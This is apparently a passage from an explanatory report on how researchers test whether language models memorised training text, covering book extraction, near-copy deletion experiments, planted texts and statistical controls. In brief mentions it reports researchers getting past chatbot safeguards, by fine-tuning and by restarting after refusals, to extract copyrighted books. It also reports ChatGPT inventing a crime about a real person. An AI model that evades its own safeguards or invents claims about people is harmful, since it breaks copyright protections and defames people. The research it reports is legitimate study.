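The researchers did not find the remaining 344 outputs anywhere. Some of these may still have come from training data, because a search engine does not cover the full text of most books, articles behind paywalls, or pages that have disappeared since a company collected them. Companies can also train on material that was never on the public web. When a search of a substitute corpus finds nothing, the origin of the text remains unknown.

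### Matching output to a single book

An investigator who suspects a particular source can compare the output with it directly. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extracting books from production language models*, using 13 books and four chatbots that were current in 2025. They gave each chatbot the opening sentence or two of a book, told it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more without supplying any other text from the book. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, they first had to get past the safeguards.

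The result was one long output to compare with a copy of the book. The researchers first removed differences that do not matter, such as capital letters and styles of quotation mark. They then compared the two texts in five steps:

1. Find the longest run of words that is identical in both texts. Repeat the search in the text before it and after it, until no shared runs are left. Each run is a block.
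2. Merge neighboring blocks if no more than 2 words separate them in either text.
3. Drop every block with fewer than 20 words.
4. Merge neighboring blocks if no more than 10 words separate them.
5. Drop every block with fewer than 100 words.

The gap between two blocks must also be about the same length in both texts, differing by at most 1 word in the first merge and 3 words in the second. This keeps the program from joining passages that do not line up.

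Suppose an output and a 1,000-word short story share six runs of 45, 30, 12, 28, 4 and 60 words. The gaps between the runs are 1, 6, 2, 25 and 15 words in both texts.

| Step | Length of the remaining blocks, in words |
|---|---|
| 1. Find identical runs | 45, 30, 12, 28, 4, 60 |
| 2. Merge across gaps of up to 2 words | 75, 40, 4, 60 |
| 3. Drop blocks under 20 words | 75, 40, 60 |
| 4. Merge across gaps of up to 10 words | 115, 60 |
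| 5. Drop blocks under 100 words | 115 |

The program keeps the 12-word run because it merges that run with its neighbor before dropping short blocks. In step 3 it drops the 4-word run, which could be a phrase like "out of the room". If the program allowed 10-word gaps from the start, it could join many such phrases and wrongly count them as a copied passage.

The final score is called near-verbatim recall:

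near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining blocks ÷ words in the whole book

In the example this is 115 ÷ 1,000, or 11.5%. The words in the gaps do not count, and neither does the last run, although its 60 identical words would easily have passed the 50-token test. Ahmed and colleagues chose strict limits because they preferred to miss some memorized text rather than count a coincidence. They count a passage only once, however often the chatbot repeats it, and their method can miss passages that come out in the wrong order. In a real case from *Frankenstein*, small differences had split a passage into six blocks. The program joined them into one block of 141 words, 9 fewer than the passage has in the book.

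The researchers ran the full procedure 45 times, once for each pair of chatbot and book that got past the opening and that they chose to pursue. Near-verbatim recall ranged from 0 to 97.5% and was 10% or less in 34 of the 45 runs.

| Chatbot | Books | Runs with recall of 10% or less | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 4 | 97.5% (*The Great Gatsby*) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 11 | 74.0% (*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*) |
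| Grok 3 | 12 | 10 | 69.0% (*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 9 | 3.9% (*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*) |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its main text gives slightly different figures for some runs, such as 95.8% instead of 92.3% for Claude on *Harry Potter*. Both figures support the conclusion that Claude reproduced almost the whole book.

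The researchers used different settings for each chatbot, so the table does not rank them by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue by the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they started again at the beginning of every chapter and retried after refusals. A low percentage can also represent a lot of text if the book is long. Grok 3's score of 1.3% on *A Game of Thrones* represents about 3,700 words.

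Ahmed and colleagues infer from the match itself that these books were in the training data. They argue that nobody could produce a hundred or more nearly identical words by chance from a prompt containing only the opening. They add that the books are easy to find in collections that developers are known or suspected to have used. For most of the books, they claim only that the recovered passages were in the training data. They claim that the whole book was there only for the four that Claude reproduced nearly in full.

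The negative control, which runs the same test on text the model cannot have been trained on, used a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoff of all four chatbots. As expected, none of them could continue its opening. The control therefore never reached the five matching steps, so it does not measure how often those steps would accept a coincidental match. All four chatbots also failed at the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that they may well have trained on, since it is in Books3, a widely circulated collection of pirated books.

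Much of the output drew on the book without matching any passage in it. GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with a pale figure coming out of the trees and a swordsman named Ser Waymar, but mostly in its own wording. Llama did much the same with *Sandman Slim*. A test that compares wording does not count such output as a match.

### Did the passages come from whole books?

Even a long match with a book does not prove that the model trained on the book itself, because people post excerpts, and sometimes entire novels, on the web. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Xinyue Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish training on the book from training on copies on the web by checking whether the passages that models reproduced were also on web pages.

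The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, training them further on the researchers' own examples. This got past the models' safeguards, and the fine-tuned models reproduced passages, some hundreds of words long, from 81 copyrighted books. How much of each book the models covered is disputed. The researchers took the 50 longest passages for each book and searched for them in two collections of web text, which contained 3.71 trillion and 4.51 trillion tokens. They searched once for exact matches and once with a soft search that ignored capitalization and punctuation. This soft search is much narrower than the one Yoneda and colleagues built, because it allows no changes in wording.

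| Search | Passages missing from both collections, average per book | Passages of over 150 words missing from both |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 61% | about 90% |
| Soft | 26% | about 13% |

The researchers also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, another collection of pirated books. They consider the two findings together strong circumstantial evidence that some leading models were trained on complete pirated copies. They argue that a model that had seen only scattered excerpts on the web should not be able to reproduce hundreds of words in a row, especially since the longest passages are almost absent from the web collections.

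That last point holds only for the exact search. Most of the long passages were on the web, but with different punctuation. For example, a website had one whole passage from *The Hunger Games*, but the exact search missed it because of details such as curly and straight quotation marks. Longer passages have more punctuation that might not match, so the exact search would miss them more often, regardless of where the model had learned them. In the soft search, the longest passages were missing less often than the average passage. This may be because they tend to come from the most popular books, which people quote and copy the most. The researchers did find that models reproduced more of the books that had more ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers.

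The 13% is probably too high as well. One passage from *Divergent* counts as missing in both searches, although one of the web collections contains most of it. The author and title appear partway through the passage on that page and interrupt the match. Neither collection covers the whole web, so passages that really are missing from both may still have been online.

The books' presence in pirated collections is also weaker evidence than it seems. Books3 alone contains more than 190,000 books, and the researchers mostly chose well-known books, so nearly all of their choices would probably have been in Books3 whether or not any of the three companies used it.

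The web search therefore does little to show that whole books were in the training data. Near-complete reproduction is better evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.5% of *1984* in the right order, and a collection of quotations is very unlikely to contain nearly every sentence of a novel, so the model must have trained on something close to a full copy. That copy could have been a pirated file, a website with the full text or a scan of a printed book. Xinyue Liu and colleagues mention that Anthropic bought and scanned millions of books to train Claude.

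### Checks that the companies run

Some companies compare their models' output with known texts before the user sees it. They do this to avoid copyright problems, but the result can also serve as evidence of where a passage came from.

Google's Gemini has a filter against "recitation". When the filter intervened in experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, Gemini stopped returning text and sent a link to documentation about guardrails for copyrighted material. Xinyue Liu and colleagues also received empty answers for *Sapiens*, *The Kite Runner*, *Twilight* and several other books. These answers came with the stop reason "RECITATION", the title of a book, and numbers for the start and end of the match.

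A stop of this kind is useful because it identifies a source and Google can search texts that outsiders cannot. It shows that Gemini's output matched something in Google's index, but not that the same text was in Gemini's training data, since Google could have built the index separately. Xinyue Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of the books in the system that runs the model. Google must keep something to compare the output with, but this could be a set of numerical fingerprints rather than readable copies.

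Neither study reports how long a match must be before the filter stops an answer. An answer getting past the filter is not good evidence that its text is new, because Gemini 2.5 Pro returned about three quarters of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* despite the filter.

GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's public computer code, does publish a threshold for its programming assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an optional filter that blocks suggestions of 150 or more characters if they match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. That is only a few lines of a typical program. The company later let programmers choose to see matching suggestions instead. According to GitHub, Copilot then notifies them of the match, the projects that contain the code, and the licences that may apply.

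Copilot checks its suggestions against an index of all public projects on GitHub, which doesn't include private projects or code on other sites. According to GitHub's documentation, matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. This figure doesn't measure how much of Copilot's output is memorized, because renamed variables can hide a match and many short pieces of code are so standard that different people write them the same way.

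According to GitHub, the comparison also includes about 150 characters of the code around the suggestion, some of which may come from the programmer. If a programmer pastes in the first half of a public function and Copilot supplies the second half, part of the matching text was already in the context.

GitHub updates the index every few months, so it can miss very new code and still contain code that its owner has deleted. It can also contain code that people published after Copilot's model finished training, including code that Copilot wrote.

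### Pages that are newer than the answer

The same problem affects any search of today's web. A page can only be the source of memorized text if it existed before the model's training cutoff. GPT-4.1's cutoff is June 2024, so it cannot have memorized a page that first appeared in 2025. If the page is a copy of something older, the investigator needs to find the older version and its date. Collections downloaded before the chatbot was released avoid this difficulty, which is one advantage they have over Google.

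A newer page may also have copied the chatbot. ChatGPT produced the story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, and several news reports online then repeated it, some quoting ChatGPT's wording. An investigator who looked only for matching text might wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had memorized one of those reports.

An investigator also has to know whether the chatbot's search tool was on, because a perfect match with a web page is no evidence of memorization if the chatbot had just fetched that page.

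These errors can also build on one another. A later model could train on the reports about Holmen, memorize a sentence from one of them, and reproduce it. A search would correctly trace the sentence to a real article in the training data, but the crime it described would still be one a chatbot had invented.

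## Experiments that remove a text and retrain the model

A search can show that a text was available to a model, but not whether the model would have produced the same words without it. Retraining the model without the text tests this directly. The text wasn't necessary if the new model still produces the passage, and it probably made the difference if the new model doesn't, although two models trained on the same data can also differ by chance.

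### Counterfactual memorization

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Chiyuan Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) turned this comparison into a score. For a document x, it is:

mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x in S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x not in S ]

S is a random sample of the training data, and A(S) is the model trained on that sample. M is the model's accuracy on x, meaning how often its first choice for the next token is right when it is given the true text up to that point. E is the average over many samples and training runs. If models trained on the document get 80% of its tokens right and models that weren't get 45%, the score is 0.35. According to *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), a large score indicates that the first group's accuracy comes from explicit exposure to the text.

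Researchers average over many models because random variation between two training runs can easily hide the effect of one document. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models with 112 million weights each, every one on a random quarter of a collection of about 2 million documents. About 100 of the models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not, so the team could use the same 400 models to score every document. They repeated this for two more collections.

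Unusual documents scored highest. A press notice in capital letters from the American Jewish Congress scored 0.65. News reports of particular events often had intermediate scores. An article about one company's new stock options scored only 0.04, because a website had published almost the same article about many other companies, and models trained without this one were still trained on the others.

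The last example shows a limit of the measure. Among documents with near-copies in the data, those with more copies tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39). The wedding-decorations sentence in C4 has tens of thousands of copies, so it would score close to zero because removing one copy would hardly affect the model. A low score means that the model doesn't depend on one particular document, but the model may still have memorized the wording.

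The researchers also used the same 400 models to test whether training on one document raises accuracy on a different text. They compared models that had trained on the document with models that hadn't. Training on one of two almost identical news reports about a book by Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on the other by 12 percentage points. The effects were weaker for text generated by Grover, an older news-writing model. The researchers measured those effects in their own small models, which had trained on only part of Grover's data, so the results are indirect evidence about what Grover itself had used.

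### Deleting every passage a model completed

Ken Ziyu Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tried deletion on a larger scale in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained four models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document in the data and let it continue with greedy decoding. If the next 25 tokens matched the document exactly, they listed the full 50-token passage. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 passages.

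They then deleted the listed passages from the training data and trained a new model of the same size from scratch. They removed any stretch of 50 tokens that shared a run of n tokens with a listed passage. At n = 50 this removes only exact copies, while at n = 5 it also removes text that shares only five consecutive tokens with a listed passage.

| Shared run that triggered deletion | Training data kept | Listed passages the new model still completed |
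|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

These figures are for the 1.6-billion-weight model. The two nearest sizes gave nearly the same results, and the smallest model still completed 48% of its passages after exact deletion. With passages of 100 tokens, the share was either 40% or 43%, because two tables in the paper give different figures. The strictest rule removed almost a third of the training data, so part of the fall in the last row may have occurred because the model had less to learn from.

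The researchers also repeated the training five times for all but the strictest rule. After exact deletion, each new model completed between 40% and 44% of the passages, but only 23% of the passages were completed by all five models. A single retrained model can therefore give a fair estimate of the overall rate but be a poor guide to any particular text.

### Why the deleted passages came back

After exact deletion, the data still contained many copies with small differences. One passage the new model completed was from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees a speedy trial by a jury of the "State and district wherein the crime shall have been committed". One remaining page had the same clause without a comma and with a lowercase "s" in "state". Another left out the words "speedy and public" and wrote "where in" as two words. Deletion missed both pages because they matched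 the original only in runs shorter than 50 tokens. A model trained on several such versions can easily produce the standard one.

Templates caused many of the other cases. A genealogy website uses the same sentences about the family's history on every surname's page. The new model completed the page for the surname Mienert-barth because the prompt contained the name and the pages for other surnames contained the remaining sentences. Similarly, presentation websites print the title of a slide show twice, so the prompt contained the title and the model only had to repeat it. Nine of the paper's 20 examples for the 10-token rule are of this type.

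Under the strictest rule, most of the passages the paper lists follow a pattern that a model can continue without having seen the page. They include the ten times table, the alphabet, US states in alphabetical order, and a calendar that pairs weekdays with dates in December. One exception is a list of American presidents with their years in office, since a model can't work out Thomas Jefferson's dates by counting. The model presumably learned the dates from pages where they appeared in another form, then assembled a list that exactly matched a deleted one.

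Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues found no passage that required more than nearby text or a recognizable pattern. They closely examined the sources of only a few passages, because searching billions of tokens for inexact copies takes a lot of computation. The paper shows six such searches, two for each of the three weaker rules. The searches also used a loose standard, counting passages as neighbors if they differed by up to 19 of 50 tokens. Still, most of the 40% disappears when the deletion also covers close copies, so the figure is not evidence that models often invent long passages that happen to match real documents.

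The result also means that even full retraining may not remove a person's data if the company deletes one version of a text and leaves the others. In the Holmen case, noyb treated full retraining as the only sure remedy.

### Teaching a model a text in pieces

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to produce the same effect on purpose. They chose six texts, most of them about 250 tokens long and too recent for the models to have trained on. The three main ones were an article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about tokens, and Google's announcement of its Willow quantum chip. The others were a news report about Taylor Swift, a paraphrase of a passage from *Harry Potter*, and a 2012 *New York Times* article about Apple. The Apple article is a weak example of an unseen text because it had been online for years before the models were trained.

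The researchers made up to 2,000 altered versions of each text and fine-tuned existing models, with between 0.5 and 9 billion weights, on those versions alone. They then gave the model the first part of the original and checked whether it produced the rest. They altered the texts in three main ways:

- **Chunks.** Each version kept one stretch of the text and replaced everything else with random tokens. Models mostly failed when the stretches were 25 tokens long, and only some succeeded at 100.
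- **Dropped tokens.** Each version had random tokens in place of some of the original ones, in different positions each time. Even the smallest model completed the post about tokens word for word after training on versions in which about half of the tokens were random.
- **Swapped capitals.** Each version changed many capital letters to small ones and the reverse. This barely affects a human reader, but the tokenizer cuts "sTRIng" into different tokens from "string". The method generally worked, although in the result that the paper prints for Karpathy's post, the completion has the right words with the wrong capitals.

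Whether dropping tokens guarantees that no n-gram survives depends on how the program chooses them. Replacing every second token separates all neighboring tokens of the original, but replacing each token with a probability of one half lets longer runs survive by chance. One printed example contains the words "like reversing a string" intact. A run of ten tokens survives at about one position in a thousand, so 1,000 versions of a 250-token text would contain more than 200 such runs. A run of 50 would almost certainly not survive anywhere. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using 50-token matches to define membership, and weaker evidence against using ten-token matches.

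### Were the texts really absent?

Cooper and colleagues reply that the retrained models do not show that extraction is unreliable, because near-copies of the deleted passages were still in the data. In their view, training on a near-copy exposes a model to the content. They therefore count a text as a member of the training data if the data contains any sequence of the same length within a stated distance of it. By that definition, a model that completes the Sixth Amendment after training on slightly different versions has memorized a member.

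The two papers, which share an author, Percy Liang, disagree less than the reply implies. Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues had already described many of the surviving passages as members under another definition, and they were mainly criticizing the definition based on n-grams. The reply also fits some of those passages better than others. In their experiments with books, Cooper and colleagues allowed up to 5 changed tokens in 50. The Sixth Amendment probably has copies that close, but a table of land and water areas for one town in Mississippi can differ from another town's table by much more. Near-copies don't matter for times tables and alphabets, because the wording is predictable anyway. Cooper and colleagues test for predictability separately, by comparing the passage with text the model cannot have seen.

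The constructed cases are harder to answer. A stretch of 100 tokens contains whole passages of 50 tokens, so the successful chunk experiments involved members even by a strict definition. Whether a text with swapped capitals counts as a member depends on how distance is measured. The altered versions are far from the original if the measure counts changed tokens, but identical to it if the measure ignores capitals. Cooper and colleagues leave the choice of measure open, so their definition can cover this case.

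Matching that allows some errors does not cover versions with dropped tokens unless the error limit is very large. When half of the tokens are random, a typical 50-token passage contains about 25 errors, five times the limit that Cooper and colleagues used for books. The chance that any passage in 1,000 versions has five or fewer errors is well below 1%. Raising the limit to 25 would include these versions, but it would also count many unrelated pages as copies because they share a template.

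The model can reconstruct the text by combining the altered versions, although none of them contains all of it. At each position, the correct token appears in about half of the versions and the random tokens differ every time, so the model can learn which token belongs there. Nobody could have made these versions without the original, so someone who concluded from the completion that the developer had used Karpathy's post would be right, even though a search for a 50-token match would find nothing. The experiment therefore shows that the usual definitions of membership fail, but it does much less to weaken the inference that a text was used in training if the model can produce a long, unpredictable completion of it. Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues say the definitions fail because they leave out information that reaches the model in other ways, such as through data preparation. They also say they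 did not manage to produce such a case from natural data.

### Memory assembled from inexact copies

Natural data contains many altered copies. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much such copies contribute to memorization. They generated 200 artificial passages of 100 tokens and chose about half at random. They inserted each of these into a public-domain book once in its exact form and nine times with alterations. They then trained existing models further on the books and measured how well the models' probabilities separated the planted passages from the withheld ones.

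The researchers repeated the experiment with different numbers of exact copies so they could express the effect of an altered copy as a number, which they call ρ. An altered copy with a ρ of 0.5 strengthens the model's memory of the passage half as much as an exact copy does.

| Change to the copy | ρ |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
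| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The first two rows give the range across four models with 1 to 3 billion weights. The other rows are for GPT-Neo, and the range for paraphrases depends on which model wrote them. Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced had a larger effect than one exact copy. The figure for copies with half their tokens replaced may help explain why dropping tokens worked so well for Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues. If that figure held for much larger numbers of copies, 1,000 of them would have the effect of at least 130 exact ones.

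Shared words mattered more than shared meaning. Replacing 15 tokens with random ones damaged the sense of a passage but still gave a ρ of 0.43, higher than any of the paraphrases. Among the paraphrases, those that kept the most original words had the strongest effect. This finding concerns memory of exact wording in fairly small models, and the researchers note that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently.

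Every planted passage also appeared once in its exact form, so the experiment shows that altered copies strengthen the memory of a text the model has seen, but not that they are enough on their own. Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues showed that they can be enough by using constructed texts, though their evidence covers only fine-tuning on a concentrated set of alterations.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for altered copies in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. They took 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times word for word. They estimated that each had, on average, about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Articles about French communes were a typical source, since they use the same sentences with a different name and a few different facts. Deleting everything that shared a 50-token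 run with the original would still leave about 2,500 copies per sequence within 20 edits. These sequences were repeated unusually often, so the totals do not apply to an ordinary paragraph from a novel.

### Planting texts on purpose

Researchers can avoid much of the uncertainty about stray copies by inserting texts into the training data themselves. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this for *Hubble*, a family of models with 1 or 8 billion weights. They trained two versions of each main model on the same web text, but added book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other material to the data for one version. Before inserting these texts, they removed 7,540 documents that matched them, then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

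When a model trained on ordinary data completes a common sentence, the sentence may be easy to predict or the model may have seen it many times, and often both are true. Random assignment in Hubble separates these explanations. The texts that appeared 256 times were no easier to predict on average than those that never appeared, so any difference in how well the model completes them must come from the training. The version trained without insertions gives a second baseline.

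A text's presence in the training data was a poor predictor of memorization unless one also knew how often and when the text had appeared. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in 500 billion tokens of training data than in 100 billion. The finished model had not memorized texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when they were inserted only in the last quarter than when they were inserted throughout. A model can therefore train on a text, perhaps many times, and show no sign of having memorized it when training ends.

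The form of the test also mattered. For one set of Wikipedia passages, the larger model's probabilities showed clear signs of memorization at 4 copies, while tests of exact reproduction began to show a difference only at 16. With biographies that appeared 16 times, the larger model could supply a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the others, but it did much worse when given only the person's name.

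Wei and colleagues also trained models on different paraphrases of each biography instead of identical copies. These models could still supply the personal details, and with many repetitions the larger one did better than its counterpart when given only a name. Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases contribute little, but the two studies measured different things. A paraphrase can teach a model where someone was born without teaching it a particular sentence about the birth. However, a model trained on paraphrases of test questions failed to answer the originals.

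### What "in the training data" can mean

When the unit is an n-gram, whether a text counts as a member depends on n. With n = 50, the Sixth Amendment passage counted as absent from data that contained several versions of it. With n = 5, deleting everything that matched the list removed 31% of the data, most of which presumably had little to do with the listed passages. No value in between avoids both problems. A distance limit like the one Cooper and colleagues propose recognizes altered copies better, but someone still has to choose the limit and the measure. A claim that a text was or wasn't in the training data is therefore incomplete without the length of the passage, the differences allowed and how they are counted. For a claim of recall, it is more useful to treat a text and its close variants as one group and ask what the model would do if trained without that group.

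Only the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude could, in principle, run this test on them, because it requires the complete training data and the exact training procedure. Even for those companies, it would be very expensive. Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues needed about eight days on a single Nvidia H100 chip to train their 1.6-billion-weight model. The computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model like Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, needs around 20,000 times as much, or more than 400 years on the same chip. Retraining only once would also leave the result for a single passage uncertain, as the five repeated runs showed. The retrained model would also differ from the chatbot that produced the answer, so even a clear result would describe what the training procedure tends to produce rather than what that particular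 chatbot did.

Outsiders can use only one part of this design, which is planting texts. A publisher can write unique passages, put a random half of them on its website, keep the rest private, and later test whether a model gives the published ones higher probabilities. According to Shilov and colleagues, earlier work on such "copyright traps" found a meaningful effect only for passages of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times, and companies that remove exact duplicates would delete most of the copies. Altered copies might survive that step. But the publisher has to plant the passages before the company collects its data, so the method cannot show where an answer came from if nobody planted passages in advance.

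## Comparing with text the model cannot have seen

Comparing different passages on the same model takes much less compute than retraining it. Researchers test the passage they suspect the model has memorized, then run the same test on similar passages that the model cannot have seen, usually because they date from after its training cutoff. If the model completes the new passages just as often, it could have completed the old one without having memorized it.

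The new passages are a negative control, like clean water that a laboratory tests for a virus. If the water tests positive, something is wrong with the test.

### Why a high probability is not enough

Researchers usually compare generation probabilities. A text's generation probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the text gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a model produces a 10-token text exactly in 35% of attempts, a 50-token text in about 0.5% and a 100-token text in about 0.003%.

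The probability of reproducing a passage exactly falls much more slowly with length when the text is predictable, such as a list of numbers. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.999, it gets 50 tokens right in 95% of attempts, whether or not it has seen the list before. A high probability alone therefore doesn't show that the model memorized the text.

Researchers can measure this probability without generating any text. They feed the model the true passage and, in a single pass, read off the probability it assigns to each token given the preceding ones. This also finds passages that one attempt with greedy decoding would miss. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage whose first 36 tokens a Pythia model reproduced correctly. The correct next token was only the second most likely,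 so greedy decoding took a different one and never returned to the original. Yet the whole 50-token passage had a probability of 16.2%, so a user who sampled tokens according to the model's probabilities would get it about once in six attempts.

Researchers still have to decide how high a probability must be to count as evidence of recall. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) set the minimum at 0.1% for 50 tokens, an average of about 87% per token. They checked this threshold with two kinds of negative control.

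In one control, the researchers tested the same Books3 books on a different model, Phi 4, whose developers say they did not train it on whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 exceeded the limit in only four small areas. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which the model had very likely learned from other sources.

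For the other control, the researchers tested the same Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training cutoff. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations exceeded the limit. Of the roughly 62,000 passages tested, only one other reached a probability of even one in 10 quadrillion.

That result shows that a model would need so many attempts to produce a passage of unseen prose that nobody will ever observe it, even if, as some argue, a model will eventually produce any text, like a monkey at a typewriter. The result also suggests that the 0.1% limit was much stricter than necessary, since it is about 10 trillion times the highest probability that unseen prose reached. But a limit that suits 50 tokens of a novel may be far too lenient for 10 tokens of an encyclopedia.

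### A test with a known error rate

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with one that depends on the controls. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the passages to test, called candidates.
2. Choose N controls, which are passages of the same kind, length and format from after the training cutoff.
3. Score candidates and controls in exactly the same way, for example by their generation probability after an opening of 50 tokens.
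4. For each candidate, compute p.

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a model has memorized an article from a regional newspaper. As controls, the investigator collects 999 articles that the newspaper published after the training cutoff. For the suspected article and each control, the investigator gives the model the first 50 tokens and records the probability it assigns to the next 50. That probability is one in a million for the suspected article and at least as high for three of the controls, so p is (1 + 3) / 1,000, or 0.4%.

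This is enough to claim memorization if the investigator decided beforehand to accept a false-positive rate of 1%, but not if the chosen rate was 0.1%, which would have required the article to score higher than all 999 controls. Only the article's rank among the controls matters, however small a probability of one in a million may look.

If the model had never seen the suspected article, the article's score would be the same kind of score as the other 999. It would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top ten by luck 10 times in 1,000. The 1 in the formula counts the candidate itself, so p can never be lower than 1 / (N + 1), and a stricter false-positive rate requires more controls. Statisticians call this method a conformal test.

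The false-positive rate holds only if a candidate the model had not seen would score like a control. The investigator must therefore select the controls by the same rule as the candidate, make sure that the model did not train on them or on close copies, and fix the procedure before looking at any scores. If the investigator searched thousands of articles for the one with the highest score and then tested it as if it had been chosen at random, the false-positive rate would no longer hold.

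The guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time. If someone tests 5,000 unseen passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about five will pass. According to Cooper and colleagues, keeping the chance of even one false claim among them to 0.1% would take about five million controls. Less demanding methods limit the expected share of false claims instead, but the researchers did not use them.

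Finally, the false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls the investigator could have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate for a particular set will usually lie between 0.03% and 0.2%. The probability that the model did not memorize the text is also different from p, because it depends on how common memorization is among texts of this kind, which the test does not measure.

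### How often short matches are false alarms

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to Wikipedia and OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They drew 5,000 passages at random from entries dated between January 2021 and the model's training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding continued it exactly.

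| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% | 89% |
| 3 tokens | about 32% | about 22% | about 70% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The floor is the share of controls that the model reproduced, with one added to the count as in the formula for p. For 10-token continuations, the floor is about a quarter of the apparent recall, so the model would be expected to reproduce that much even if it had never seen the text. A researcher who tested only the training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization. The comparison does not identify which of the reproduced training passages were lucky guesses.

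For 50-token continuations, the floor of 0.04% comes from a single control passage, which turned out to contain older text that the model could have trained on. The model therefore reproduced none of the new passages. This is good support for the 50-token rule, which researchers had already adopted for other reasons, but it covers only one model, one kind of text and one attempt per passage.

Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, so the researchers also compared generation probabilities, setting the limit so that about 0.1% of unseen passages would exceed it. For 10 tokens the limit was 0.95, because the model was almost certain to reproduce a few of the unseen passages exactly. For 50 tokens it was about nine in a million. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they judged 1.06% of the training passages to be memorized using the 10-token test and 2.64% using the 50-token test. The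 50-token test found more memorization even though the model reproduced far fewer of the longer continuations in a single attempt.

The comparison also helps with models of different sizes. Larger models are better at predicting all kinds of text, so they might reproduce more of their training data without having memorized more of it. In a version of the 50-token experiment with a slightly different sampling rule, the rates after subtraction were 2.74%, 3.68% and 3.70% for the OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, respectively. At this false-positive rate, the two larger models have nearly the same result, and both are clearly higher than the smallest.

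A text dated after the training cutoff can still contain older writing. When the researchers checked the 2024 entries more thoroughly, they found 12 that reused older text, most of them among the highest-scoring controls. At the strictest setting, where a candidate must outscore every control, removing the 12 raised the share of passages judged memorized from 0.44% to 3.06%. Old text among the controls makes the test miss real memorization, but it does not make the test report memorization that did not occur.

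These results are relevant to the dispute over how much of each book the fine-tuned models reproduced in the study by Xinyue Liu and colleagues. Their main measure counts any run of at least five words that an output shares with the book. The researchers asked for 100 outputs per excerpt, so by Cooper's calculation, a book divided into 300 excerpts would have 30,000 outputs, with about 100 times as much text as the book itself. A five-word match counted wherever it occurred in the book, and if the same five words occurred there six times, all six places counted as reproduced. The program also split words at punctuation, so "don't" counted as two words. Coverage measured this way reached 85–90% for some books.

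Five words are about seven tokens, and with so many attempts and so many places to match, some of that coverage must be coincidence. Only a negative control, such as running the same procedure on novels published after the cutoff, could show how much, and the paper reports no such experiment. Cooper, who helped develop a different measure of how much of a book a model has memorized, writes that he cannot tell whether the coverage figures are exaggerated or mostly wrong, but he accepts the matches of hundreds of words as genuine.

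### Four books and their successors

People often want to know about one particular book rather than a random sample of passages. To test individual books, Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a later book by the same author. About every ten characters in each book, they gave the 70-billion-weight model 50 tokens and measured the probability it assigned to the next 50.

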